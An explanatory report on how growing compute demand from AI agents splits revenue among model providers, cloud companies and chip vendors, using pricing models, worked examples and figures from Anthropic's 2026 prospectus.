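# How Rising Demand for Compute Divides Value Between AI Model Providers and Hardware Vendors

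## Who sells what in AI, and how value is measured

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop AI models and sell access to them, but they mostly run the models on processing capacity, known as compute, that they rent from data-centre owners. Those owners buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which buy the parts from a small number of factories. Each company in this chain keeps some of what the customer spends. As AI systems take on longer jobs that need more compute, the division of that money affects what AI work costs and who can afford it.

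Suppose a software firm pays $100 to have an AI system search its code for security flaws. How much of the $100 does each supplier keep?

### Following one payment back

Customers pay the model provider, the company that developed the model and sells access to it. Sometimes they instead pay an application company, such as the maker of a coding tool, which buys access wholesale from the provider. The provider usually charges by the token, a short piece of text. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*, the price depends on the model and on whether the token is input, output or cached (stored from an earlier request).

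The provider then pays a cloud company, which owns data centres and rents out compute. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the large clouds as the main source of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Together with Meta and Oracle, they owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Cloud companies fund some of the rent they collect. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes deals in which a cloud company invests billions in a model provider and the provider agrees to use that company's data centres.

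The cloud company buys its chips from a hardware vendor, most often Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre sales go to four or five very large customers. Many of the machines reach these customers through server makers and distributors. Customers such as Google and Amazon also compete with Nvidia by designing their own AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, was planning in April 2026 to sell them to outside buyers such as Anthropic.

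Nvidia owns no chip factories. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung as the makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors. Nvidia buys memory separately, from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai to assemble and test the finished product. The most important memory for AI is high-bandwidth memory, fast stacked memory fitted beside the processor, and the same three companies make all of it. TSMC joins processor and memory in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory grew from roughly half of the four leading American chip designers' spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The supply chain also includes power companies and the Dutch firm ASML, the only seller of the machines needed to print the most advanced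 chips.

An invented split of the $100, in round numbers, makes the accounting easier to follow.

| Company | Receives | Pays out in direct costs | Keeps, before research and overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $100 | $50 to the cloud company | $50 |
| Cloud company | $50 | $30 for chips, $10 for power and buildings | $10 |
| Chip designer | $30 | $8 for memory, $4 for wafers and packaging | $18 |
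| Memory maker | $8 | $4 for materials and running the plant | $4 |
| Chip factory | $4 | $2 for materials and running the plant | $2 |

In practice, the chip designer collects its $30 long before the software firm places the order, because the cloud company buys the chip outright and recovers the cost over years of rental. If demand disappears in the meantime, the cloud company is left with a chip it cannot rent out. Some companies also operate at several points in the chain. Google designs chips, rents out compute and sells its own models, so much of what one part of it supplies to another has no market price. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes.

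Industry totals are also an unreliable way to work out the split between model providers and hardware vendors. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A chip designer's total sales therefore include many chips that never served a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, and dividing those sales by the providers' revenue gives a ratio with no clear meaning.

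### Tokens, training and inference

Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings* defines a token as a chunk of text with its numerical ID. A model takes in a list of these IDs and produces more of them. Each company splits text in its own way, so token counts for the same text can differ widely. PPC Land, a trade publication, cites a Tamil document that came to 42,124 tokens with the scheme for Google's Gemini models and 103,990 with the one for Alibaba's Qwen. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more to use on the same text.

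AI compute is used for training and inference. Training builds the model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips working together. Inference uses the finished model to produce output. Training a given model costs the same however many customers use it, while the cost of inference rises with every job. Inference's share of AI compute has been growing. A Deloitte forecast, quoted in the asset manager Vontobel's essay *Open vs. closed models*, puts it at about two-thirds in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. NVIDIA, which sells chips for both uses, also describes inference as the larger workload now.

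Agents are a large part of the reason. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test, looks at the result, and chooses the next step. At each step, the software sends the model the whole history of the job so far. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, explains that token use therefore grows with both the number of steps and the length of the history at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads a total of 110,000 tokens in a 10-step job and 10.1 million in a 100-step job, about 92 times as many.

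*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of tokens agents use on real software-repair tasks with the number used in ordinary conversations about code. Eight models attempted 500 tasks four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds, and about 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in one go. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight, but agents re-read earlier text because of how they work, not because of any one model.

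Providers cache the results of processing the earlier history and charge a much lower rate when the model needs it again. This reduces the price of re-reading but not the number of tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose costs Bai and colleagues analyzed in detail, these discounted re-reads were still the largest item in both dollars and tokens.

Token counts are a poor guide to how much useful work a customer gets. When an agent attempted the same task four times, its most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest. Success rose a little between the cheapest attempt and the next one up, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. These results don't show that a larger token budget (the most tokens a model may use on one attempt) never helps, because nobody in this experiment set the budgets. An attempt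 may have cost more because it was going badly, but the customer still paid for it. A flat monthly subscription suits chat, where a typical person's use is fairly predictable, much better than it suits agents, so Bai and colleagues expect charging by use to persist.

### Margin, profit and scarcity rent

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what a company sold. The chip designer in the table receives $30 and pays $12 for components, so its gross margin is 60%.

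Operating income also subtracts research, sales and administration costs. If the designer spends $3 on these for each job, its $18 of gross profit becomes $15 of operating income. The model provider keeps $50 of the $100 after paying for compute, but if training the next model, salaries and marketing come to $55 per job, it makes an operating loss of $5. Its gross margin depends heavily on how it accounts for training. A provider that books training as research can report a high gross margin and a large loss in the same year.

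Value capture is the part of the value a product creates that a company keeps as profit. If the search for flaws is worth $300 to the software firm and the chip designer makes $15 in profit from it, the designer captures 5% of that value.

Scarcity rent is the extra profit that goes to the owner of something whose supply cannot grow quickly. If a memory maker would sell a part for as little as $300, but buyers who are short of parts bid it up to $500, $200 of the price is scarcity rent.

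The scarcest input to AI chips can change within a year. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's chip-packaging capacity was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded it, high-bandwidth memory became the main shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Advanced wafers were a milder problem because the four big American chip designers took only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025, and could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. They had no similar group of buyers to outbid for packaging or high-bandwidth memory, which go almost entirely into AI chips.

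Vontobel, an investor, applies the same reasoning to compute as a whole. It predicts that as long as demand exceeds supply, the owners of chips and electrical power will earn the economic rent, however cheap models become. That shortage could end, and cloud companies would then have to compete on price because they can all download and host the same free models.

Some high profits have little to do with shortage. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti) attributes Nvidia's position to its early start and to CUDA, the software that programmers use to run work on its chips, which makes it hard to switch to a rival's. More factories would reduce a scarcity rent, but they would not directly make it easier to switch away from CUDA. The maker of a scarce part also does not always receive the scarcity rent. If a buyer signed a contract for memory at $300 before the market price reached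 $500, the buyer keeps the $200 difference, at least until the contract ends.

### Three meanings of "capturing value"

People who argue about which companies capture the value of AI often mean different things by "capture". One may mean that a company has a high margin, another that it earns a large profit in dollars, and a third that it gets most of the newly created value. The hypothetical payment shows how much these measures can differ.

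Suppose a better model comes out and finds more flaws, raising the value of the search to the software firm from $300 to $400. The provider raises its price from $100 to $120. The new model needs more compute, so the provider's payment to the cloud company rises from $50 to $60. The cloud company passes the whole increase on to the chip designer, which now receives $40 instead of $30. The designer's component costs also rise, from $12 to $18.

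The chip designer's gross margin has fallen from 60% to 55%, while its gross profit has risen from $18 to $22. Of the $100 of new value, the designer has received $4, the provider $10, the makers of components $6 before their own costs, and the customer, a software firm, $80. The designer's year looks bad by margin and good by gross profit, but neither measure shows that most of the new value went to the software firm.

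Company accounts are enough to resolve disputes about margins or dollars, but measuring new value also requires knowing what the work was worth to the customer and what would have happened without the new model. Vontobel points out that the users' gain appears on no income statement. Anthropic's accounts for 2026, for example, set its revenue against its compute costs but do not show what its customers gained. That gain has to be estimated from other evidence, such as what the customer would have paid a human expert for the same search, and such estimates are much rougher than audited figures.

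### Why security depends on the price of compute

An attacker can buy the same search for software flaws as the code's owner, and use the results to break in rather than make repairs. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how far extra tokens improve AI cyberattacks. If more tokens improve both attack and defence, the price of a token, which includes every margin along the supply chain, helps determine how much of either anyone can do. A hospital with $10,000 to spend on checking its software can afford 100 searches at $100 each, but only 83 at $120. When compute runs short, the companies that hold the capacity decide whom to serve first, so even a customer with the money may have to wait.

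## What happens to revenue when a task needs more tokens

Agents use far more tokens than chats do. Who pays for the extra computation, and who earns revenue from it, depends mostly on how model providers charge customers and how hardware owners charge model providers.

Let V be the value of a finished task to the customer. The task takes T tokens, the provider charges p per token, and each token costs the provider c. The customer gains V − pT, and the provider earns (p − c)T before research and overheads.

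Suppose a search for software flaws is worth $150 and takes 2 million tokens. The provider charges $5 per million tokens and spends $3 per million running the model. $2 of that pays for chips and memory, and $1 pays for power, buildings and the cloud company's margin. The customer pays $10, of which hardware vendors receive $4, the provider keeps $4, and the remaining $2 covers the other costs.

We can reasonably assign most of c to hardware. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the pricing of model use, attributes the cost of an additional token to processor time, memory bandwidth and energy. That cost falls when a provider keeps its chips busier, but treating c as constant is good enough here. Now suppose the same search needs ten times as many tokens, with V unchanged.

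### Payment per token

If the customer pays by the token, the bill rises from $10 to $100. Hardware vendors together receive $40 instead of $4, as does the provider. The customer still gains $50, so the work continues.

| Tokens needed | Price per million | Customer pays | Hardware vendors receive | Provider keeps | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $5.00 | $10 | $4 | $4 | $140 |
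| 20 million | $5.00 | $100 | $40 | $40 | $50 |
| 30 million | $5.00 | $150 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| 40 million | $3.75 | $150 | $80 | $30 | $0 |
| 50 million | $3.00 | $150 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

At the posted price, the customer will buy at most V/p, or 30 million tokens. If the job needs more, the customer stops buying and both revenues drop to zero. The provider can keep the job by cutting its price. Hardware revenue then keeps rising while the provider's margin disappears, as the last two rows of the table show. Past 50 million tokens, the job is worth doing only if the hardware also becomes cheaper. A real provider usually posts one price for everyone, so a cut that keeps this job also reduces its margin on all the others, and it may prefer to lose the customer.

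The limit rises if the extra tokens produce a better result. If the longer search finds more flaws and is worth $400 to the customer, the customer will pay for up to 80 million tokens.

Charging per token has some theoretical support. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) modelled buyers who differ in how much work they have, what it is worth to them and how long they can wait. It found that the most profitable price for a task did not depend on the buyer's volume, which is also true of a flat price per token. But per-token pricing also gives the provider a reason to use more tokens than the task needs. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) points out that services can charge for internal reasoning that the end user never sees. In the example, the provider earns $2 on every extra million tokens, useful or not, until the customer gives up or finds a cheaper rival.

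### A flat subscription

Now suppose the customer pays $100 a month and runs ten searches. If each search uses 2 million tokens, the ten cost the provider $60, of which $40 goes to hardware vendors, and the provider keeps $40. If each uses 20 million tokens, the ten cost $600, of which $400 goes to hardware vendors. The customer still pays $100, so the provider loses $500. The provider is $540 worse off than before, with $360 of that going to hardware vendors and $180 to power, buildings and the cloud company.

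The provider now wants fewer tokens per task. It can send easy requests to a cheaper model or cap usage. A $100 fee covers the cost of about 33 million tokens, which is less than two of the longer searches use.

GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's software code, had this problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. Its plans counted requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. Announcing a change in April, GitHub (2026) wrote that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" and that the old system was no longer sustainable. From June 1 it kept its monthly prices but converted them into credits, which customers use up at each model's published token rates. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, and customers can buy more. Simple code completion remains unlimited. GitHub is an application company, though,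 and not mainly a model provider. To the extent that it bought models by the token, the heavy use that raised GitHub's costs also raised its suppliers' revenue.

It is hard to establish how common such changes are. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) surveyed public pricing pages in September 2026, and 23 of the 52 AI-native companies it examined published no prices. Only seven companies could be followed from 2023 to 2026, and one of these, Gamma, replaced a flat fee with a subscription that has a usage quota. The survey also describes sellers that charge by result. Intercom, for example, charges a fixed amount for each conversation its customer-service agent resolves. If a conversation takes ten times as many tokens, the seller pays for the extra tokens, as it would under a subscription.

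### Fixed capacity

Both examples so far assume that the provider can get as much compute as it wants at $3 per million tokens. Suppose instead that all the available chips together can produce 100 million tokens a day. Ten customers each want one search a day. The first values it at $500, the second at $450, and so on down to $50 for the tenth.

When a search takes 2 million tokens, all ten customers together need only 20 million, which leaves spare capacity. When a search takes 20 million tokens, it costs $100 at the old price. Nine customers would still pay that, but there is capacity for only five. The price can rise until only five want to buy. It can go as high as $300 a search, or $15 per million tokens, which is what a search is worth to the fifth customer, the marginal user. The customer from the first example, whose search is worth $150, drops out.

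The 100 million tokens now sell for $1,500 instead of $500. The extra $1,000 is scarcity rent, and who receives it depends on who can change prices first. If the provider raises its price while its compute still costs $3 per million tokens, its gross profit rises from $200 to $1,200. If its suppliers raise their price to $13 per million first, they receive the $1,000 and the provider still makes $200. If nobody changes a price, nine customers compete for five places, and the five who get them keep the rent. In that case, a search worth $150 may run while one worth $500 waits.

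The supplier that owns the installed chips has the advantage. A cloud company can charge more for them at the next lease, while the chip designer has already sold them and can raise its price only on new chips.

Model providers can change their posted prices overnight, but they rarely do. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on July 30, 2026. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google had scheduled the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on December 1. Because Google announced that increase at launch, it looks more like the end of an introductory offer than a response to scarcity. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, and found that the list prices of closed models changed in only 4.8% of the months they were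 on sale. Providers mostly change prices by releasing a new version at a new price.

Model providers can also charge extra for speed. McDougall and Sankaralingam calculated that, on clusters of eight Nvidia chips, a seller offering both a fast and a slow service would make 26–66% more profit than with the best single service. The gain came when hardware was expensive relative to the value of a request, as it would be in a shortage.

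How far prices rise depends on who is buying. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers as the most sensitive to price, businesses that have built models into their products as much less sensitive, and continuous uses such as industrial robots as hardly sensitive at all. The paper argues that as the less sensitive uses grow, a given shortage will raise prices more, as it does in electricity markets. As with electricity, buyers also can't stockpile tokens before a shortage.

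### How strongly customers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. When customers pay per token, a task that needs ten times as many tokens has ten times the price. If the elasticity is −0.7 across the whole price rise, customers keep about a fifth of their tasks (10 to the power −0.7 is 0.2). At ten times the tokens per task, total tokens double, and so does revenue for both providers and hardware vendors. Revenue doesn't change if the elasticity is −1, and it halves if the elasticity is −1.3.

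Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −0.7 for the typical model version, using OpenRouter data from February 2024 to May 2026. But they found no usable event that moved prices for reasons unrelated to quality, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing expensive versions with cheap ones. If the expensive ones have advantages that the benchmarks miss, customers are more sensitive to price than −0.7 implies. The estimate also fits badly with how businesses behave, because a company whose sales fall by only 0.7% when it raises its price by 1% should keep raising it.

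OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found a much larger response in a natural experiment, a 19-day promotion in July and August 2026 when OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna. For most of that time, the discount was 60% on Terra and 90% on Luna. Daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of a third model, Sol, which came out on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose by only 11%, so the normal growth of a new product does not fully explain the jump.

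At those discounts, spending rose to roughly 2.2 times its earlier level for Terra and 1.4 times for Luna. The computation needed to serve the two models rose much more. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that one piece of OpenAI's engineering work cut serving costs by 20%, but savings of that size offset only a small part of a 13.8-fold increase in tokens. For a single model, a price cut can therefore increase demand for hardware far more than it increases the provider's revenue.

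The effect is smaller for the whole market because about three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. When a customer moves a job from one provider to another, the model revenue moves too, but the job still needs chips. The response to a discount on one model is therefore a poor guide to what happens when tasks get longer on every model at once and customers can't avoid the increase by switching. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, describes overall demand as inelastic, with businesses paying high prices for important work and hobbyists going wherever prices are low.

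Over several years, customers have spent most of the savings on better models. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year, while the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17%. Weekly use of OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. This growth can't all be a response to price, because the models improved and OpenRouter gained customers over the same period. Some people still call it a Jevons paradox, in which cheaper use of a resource increases total consumption.

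### Two markups in a row

So far c has been a given number. In practice, hardware vendors also choose their prices, and they add a markup before the provider adds its own, which economists call double marginalisation.

Suppose customers buy Q tasks at a price of P = 100 − Q. The hardware for each task costs 20 to make, and there are no other costs. A single company that makes the hardware and sells the tasks earns a profit of (P − 20)(100 − P). Its profit is highest at a price of 60, where it sells 40 tasks and earns 1,600.

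If the single company is split into a hardware vendor that charges w per task and a provider that pays w, the provider maximises its profit by selling (100 − w)/2 tasks. The vendor anticipates this and sets w at 60, which maximises its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The provider then sells 20 tasks at 80 each. The vendor earns 40 per task, or 800 in total, and the provider earns 20 per task, or 400. Their combined profit of 1,200 is a quarter less than the single company made, and customers get half as many tasks at a higher price. Each company ignores how its markup reduces the other's sales. If a cloud company with similar market power stands between them and adds a third markup, sales fall to 10 tasks at 90 each, and the three companies' combined profit falls to 700.

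If longer tasks raise the hardware cost from 20 to 40, the two separate companies sell 15 tasks at 85. The vendor makes a profit of 450 and the provider 225. Both earn less than before, but the vendor still earns exactly twice as much as the provider. With demand of this shape, higher compute needs reduce the total profit without changing how it is divided. The division changes with the kind of deal the two companies have.

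A two-part price can remove the extra markup. If the vendor charges its cost of 20 per task plus a fixed fee, the provider sells 40 tasks at 60 each and makes 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both better off, and the exact fee depends on their bargaining power. Fixed fees work less well when there are many buyers of different sizes. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, notes that an access fee can make adopting the technology unprofitable for some businesses.

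A long contract mainly decides who gains or loses when demand changes. Suppose the vendor has promised as much hardware as the provider wants at a price of 60, and demand then rises to P = 140 − Q. The provider sells 40 tasks at 100, and each company makes a profit of 1,600. If the vendor could change its price, it would charge 80 and make 1,800, while the provider would make 900.

The provider usually gives something in return for that protection, such as a promise to pay for a minimum quantity. Suppose it has committed to buy 20 units at 60 each and demand falls to P = 80 − Q. Its best option is to sell all 20 at 60, which exactly covers the 1,200 it owes. The provider makes nothing, and the vendor still makes 800. Without the contract, the vendor would have had to cut its price to 50, and would have made 450 while the provider made 225. Actual commitments of this kind are large. Peterson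 cites a report that Anthropic must pay for roughly 80% of at least $518 billion in infrastructure even if it doesn't use it.

Integration removes the second markup entirely, as when Google runs its own models on chips it designed. But *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models an integrated provider that sells model access to application companies while competing with them through its own application. Such a provider can gain by giving its rivals worse service, even without raising their price. The incentive is weaker when rivals can easily switch providers.

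### A published model of the AI supply chain

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one part of the chain more fully. In the paper, one AI model provider serves two competing application companies, such as the makers of two legal assistants. Each company can improve its product by fine-tuning, which means training the provider's model further on the company's own data.

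The provider moves first and sets two prices, one for fine-tuning and one for inference. The application companies then decide how much data to use, and after that what to charge. If x is the amount of data, a product's quality q is a base level plus x. Demand for the first company's product is

d₁ = 1 − p₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ − q₂),

where p is the price to consumers, and a and b measure how fiercely the two compete on price and on quality. The provider collects the inference price on every unit of d and the fine-tuning price on every unit of x, and pays a compute cost of kx². The application companies pay those two prices, plus a cost of their own, mx², for preparing the data.

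When compute gets cheaper (k falls), the provider's profit and the benefit to consumers always rise, but the application companies can end up worse off. The provider lowers its fine-tuning price, and both companies use more data to keep up with each other, which raises their data costs. The better products also attract more use, so the provider may raise its inference price. If k was high initially, the companies were doing little fine-tuning, so the lower fine-tuning price saves them too little to offset the higher data costs and any increase in the inference price.

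For example, when a, b and m are all 1 and base quality is zero, a fall in k from 10 to 2 raises the provider's profit by 12% and lowers each application company's by about 3%. A further fall to 0.5 raises the provider's profit by 12% and each application company's by 10%. Qian and colleagues find the same pattern for compute subsidies like Beijing's, which cover up to 30% of a company's computing costs. The provider always gains from a subsidy, but the application companies may not.

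The result that cheaper compute always benefits the provider depends on where the saving comes from. In this model, k is a given number that no chip maker sets. A chip maker with market power could charge more for better chips because they are worth more to the provider, as the vendor does in the double-markup example, and the provider might then keep only a small part of the saving. The equations also include no compute cost for inference, and every query uses one unit. The model therefore cannot represent a task that suddenly needs ten times as many tokens, although most of the extra cost of agents comes from such increases. The model also has only one provider, so no rival can force it to pass its savings on.

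### Telling the three arrangements apart

The most useful number in company accounts is the revenue-to-compute ratio, a provider's revenue divided by its total compute cost. It starts at 1.67 in all three examples because the provider charges $5 for every $3 it spends on compute.

| | Payment per token | Flat subscription | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Rise until tasks cost more than they are worth | Rise until the provider caps use | Stay at the limit |
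| Provider's revenue | Rises in step with tokens | Follows the number of subscribers | Rises with the price |
| Revenue-to-compute ratio after the tenfold rise | 1.67 | 0.17 | 5 if the provider reprices first, 1.15 if its suppliers do |
| Other signs | Customers shorten jobs or choose cheaper models | Usage caps and credits | Queues, closed sign-ups, surcharges for speed |

Most providers sell both subscriptions and tokens, so their accounts will show a mixture of the two. GitHub showed signs of two arrangements at once. It stopped letting businesses sign up online for Copilot to protect the service's reliability, and shortly afterwards it replaced its request-based plans with credits.

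Totals can also mislead. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where the number of OpenAI tokens nearly doubled between June and July 2026 but their value at list prices grew by only about 15%. The average price per token must have fallen by around 40%. Price cuts or a shift to smaller models could explain the drop, so testing for scarcity requires tracking the price of one model over time.

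A provider's revenue-to-compute ratio can rise even if the provider isn't collecting scarcity rent. If it has already paid for chips that stood partly idle, new customers add revenue and hardly any cost, so the ratio improves with no change in price. Rental prices for chips help to separate the two explanations. If the provider is only filling idle chips, it has no reason to bid for more, and rental prices should stay flat. In a shortage, rental prices on new leases should climb, and they show how much the provider will have to pay when its own contracts run out.

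## Anthropic's 2026 accounts: revenue against compute costs

Until autumn 2026, most of what outsiders knew about leading model providers' finances came from leaks and estimates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company files before it sells shares to the public, provided the first detailed public accounts. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2. The 2026 figures are unaudited. The company's shares began trading in November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

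### The ratio quarter by quarter

Anthropic reports its ratio of revenue to compute costs as "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute cost $5.6 billion. For the third quarter, *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $16.956 billion, compute costs of $9.863 billion and a ratio of 1.72.

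Most of the missing quarterly compute costs can be calculated from other figures. Subtracting the third quarter of 2026 from the nine-month total of $18.808 billion leaves $8.945 billion for the first half, and subtracting the second quarter from that leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that third-quarter compute spending rose 382% from a year earlier, so it was about $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

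| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute cost ($ billion) | Ratio | Compute cost per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.50 | $201 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.68 | $148 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 | $145 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | $72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | $48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | $58 |

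Throughout 2025, Anthropic paid its compute suppliers more than it received from customers, and investors covered the difference. By the second quarter of 2026, it was paying suppliers less than half of its revenue.

From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute costs by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each additional dollar.

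Sacra puts usage-based charges at 79% of revenue in the first nine months and subscriptions at 21%, so Anthropic is much closer to the payment-per-token example than to the flat subscription. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Longer agent jobs and a larger number of jobs must both have contributed to this increase, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

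### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme.

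The donation charge, which involved no cash, was more than three times the loss. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%. But adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

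The choice of measure also determines whether a prominent forecast was right. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in profit in the third quarter. Adjusted profit was comfortably above $1 billion, but operating income was more than $1.5 billion below that threshold.

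The donation charge can't explain the fall in the revenue-to-compute ratio, because it isn't a compute cost. The higher price of short-term compute may explain all of it. Anthropic hasn't said how much "significantly more" short-term compute costs. If it cost 25% more than long-term compute, the same capacity at long-term prices would have saved $1.0 billion, and the ratio would have been 1.91. At 50% more, the saving would have been $1.7 billion and the ratio 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. This assumes that Anthropic bought little short-term compute in the second quarter. If it was already buying a lot, the premium must have been higher, or the ratio fell partly because Anthropic bought more compute for research.

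Anthropic did not pass the higher cost on to customers, and its prices fell. According to Nolan, cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Adding that back raises the third-quarter ratio only to 1.78, so compute costs account for much more of the decline than price cuts do.

In the fixed-capacity example, whoever could change prices first received the scarcity rent. In the third quarter, this seems to have been the companies renting out chips. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, another SemiAnalysis article, found that the price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100, an older chip, had already risen 40% by May from its low in October 2025. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so the increase is good evidence of a shortage. Multi-year contracts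 protected Anthropic from rising prices, except where it had to buy compute at short notice. It now plans to replace this short-term compute with long-term capacity, under commitments that total about $895 billion.

### Serving customers and doing research

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

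If we take serving as exactly a third, it cost $3.0 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The rest of the half-year's accounts then look like this:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | $100 |
| Compute for serving customers | 3.0 | $18 |
| Left after serving | 13.3 | $82 |
| Compute for research | 6.0 | $37 |
| Staff, sales and all other costs | 8.0 | $49 |
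| Operating loss | 0.7 | $4 |

Anthropic therefore had an inference margin of at least 82%, counting only compute as a cost, but still made an operating loss of 4%. Its gross margin would be somewhat lower because serving customers involves other direct costs. If serving took only a quarter of the compute, the inference margin would be 86%, but the loss would still be $0.7 billion.

If Anthropic's costs other than compute are a share *o* of revenue, it breaks even when the ratio of revenue to compute costs is 1/(1 − *o*). In the second quarter, these other costs were 43% of revenue, so Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.77 and had 2.08. In the third quarter, they were 45%, including donations, so it needed 1.82 but had 1.72. Without the donation charge, it would have needed 1.50.

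An older estimate suggests that the ratio improved so much after 2025 because both inference and research costs fell relative to revenue. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference compute and $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The $6.8 billion total is a little below the $7.3 billion that the filing's figures imply, but close enough for a rough comparison. For every $100 of revenue in 2025, inference cost about $60 and research compute about $91. In the first half of 2026, they cost $18 and $37.

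Research accounts for more than half of the improvement ($54 of the $96). Anthropic's research compute spending per half-year nearly tripled from 2025, but its revenue grew about sevenfold. The other $42 came from lower serving costs relative to price, which is what people mean by rising inference margins.

### Why inference margins rose

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. They concluded that AI laboratories were now capturing nearly all the value, after capturing almost none in 2025. SemiAnalysis is also an enthusiastic Claude customer, with spending that has reached a rate of $10.95 million a year, but the 82% calculated from the prospectus figures suggests that its estimate was, if anything, too low.

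A rise from 38% to 70% means the cost of serving fell from 62 cents to 30 cents per dollar of revenue. This can happen because each token costs less to produce or because customers pay more for it.

The cost of producing tokens has fallen sharply, partly because of software. Nishball and colleagues measured how fast Nvidia's B300 chip runs DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. Without special software, each chip produced about 1,000 tokens per second. Spreading the model's specialised parts across many chips, and using separate chips to read the prompt and write the answer, raised this to about 8,000. When the model also predicted several tokens at a time, each chip reached about 14,000. The hardware and electricity cost roughly the same in all three cases, so the last setup produces a token for about a fourteenth of the cost of the first.

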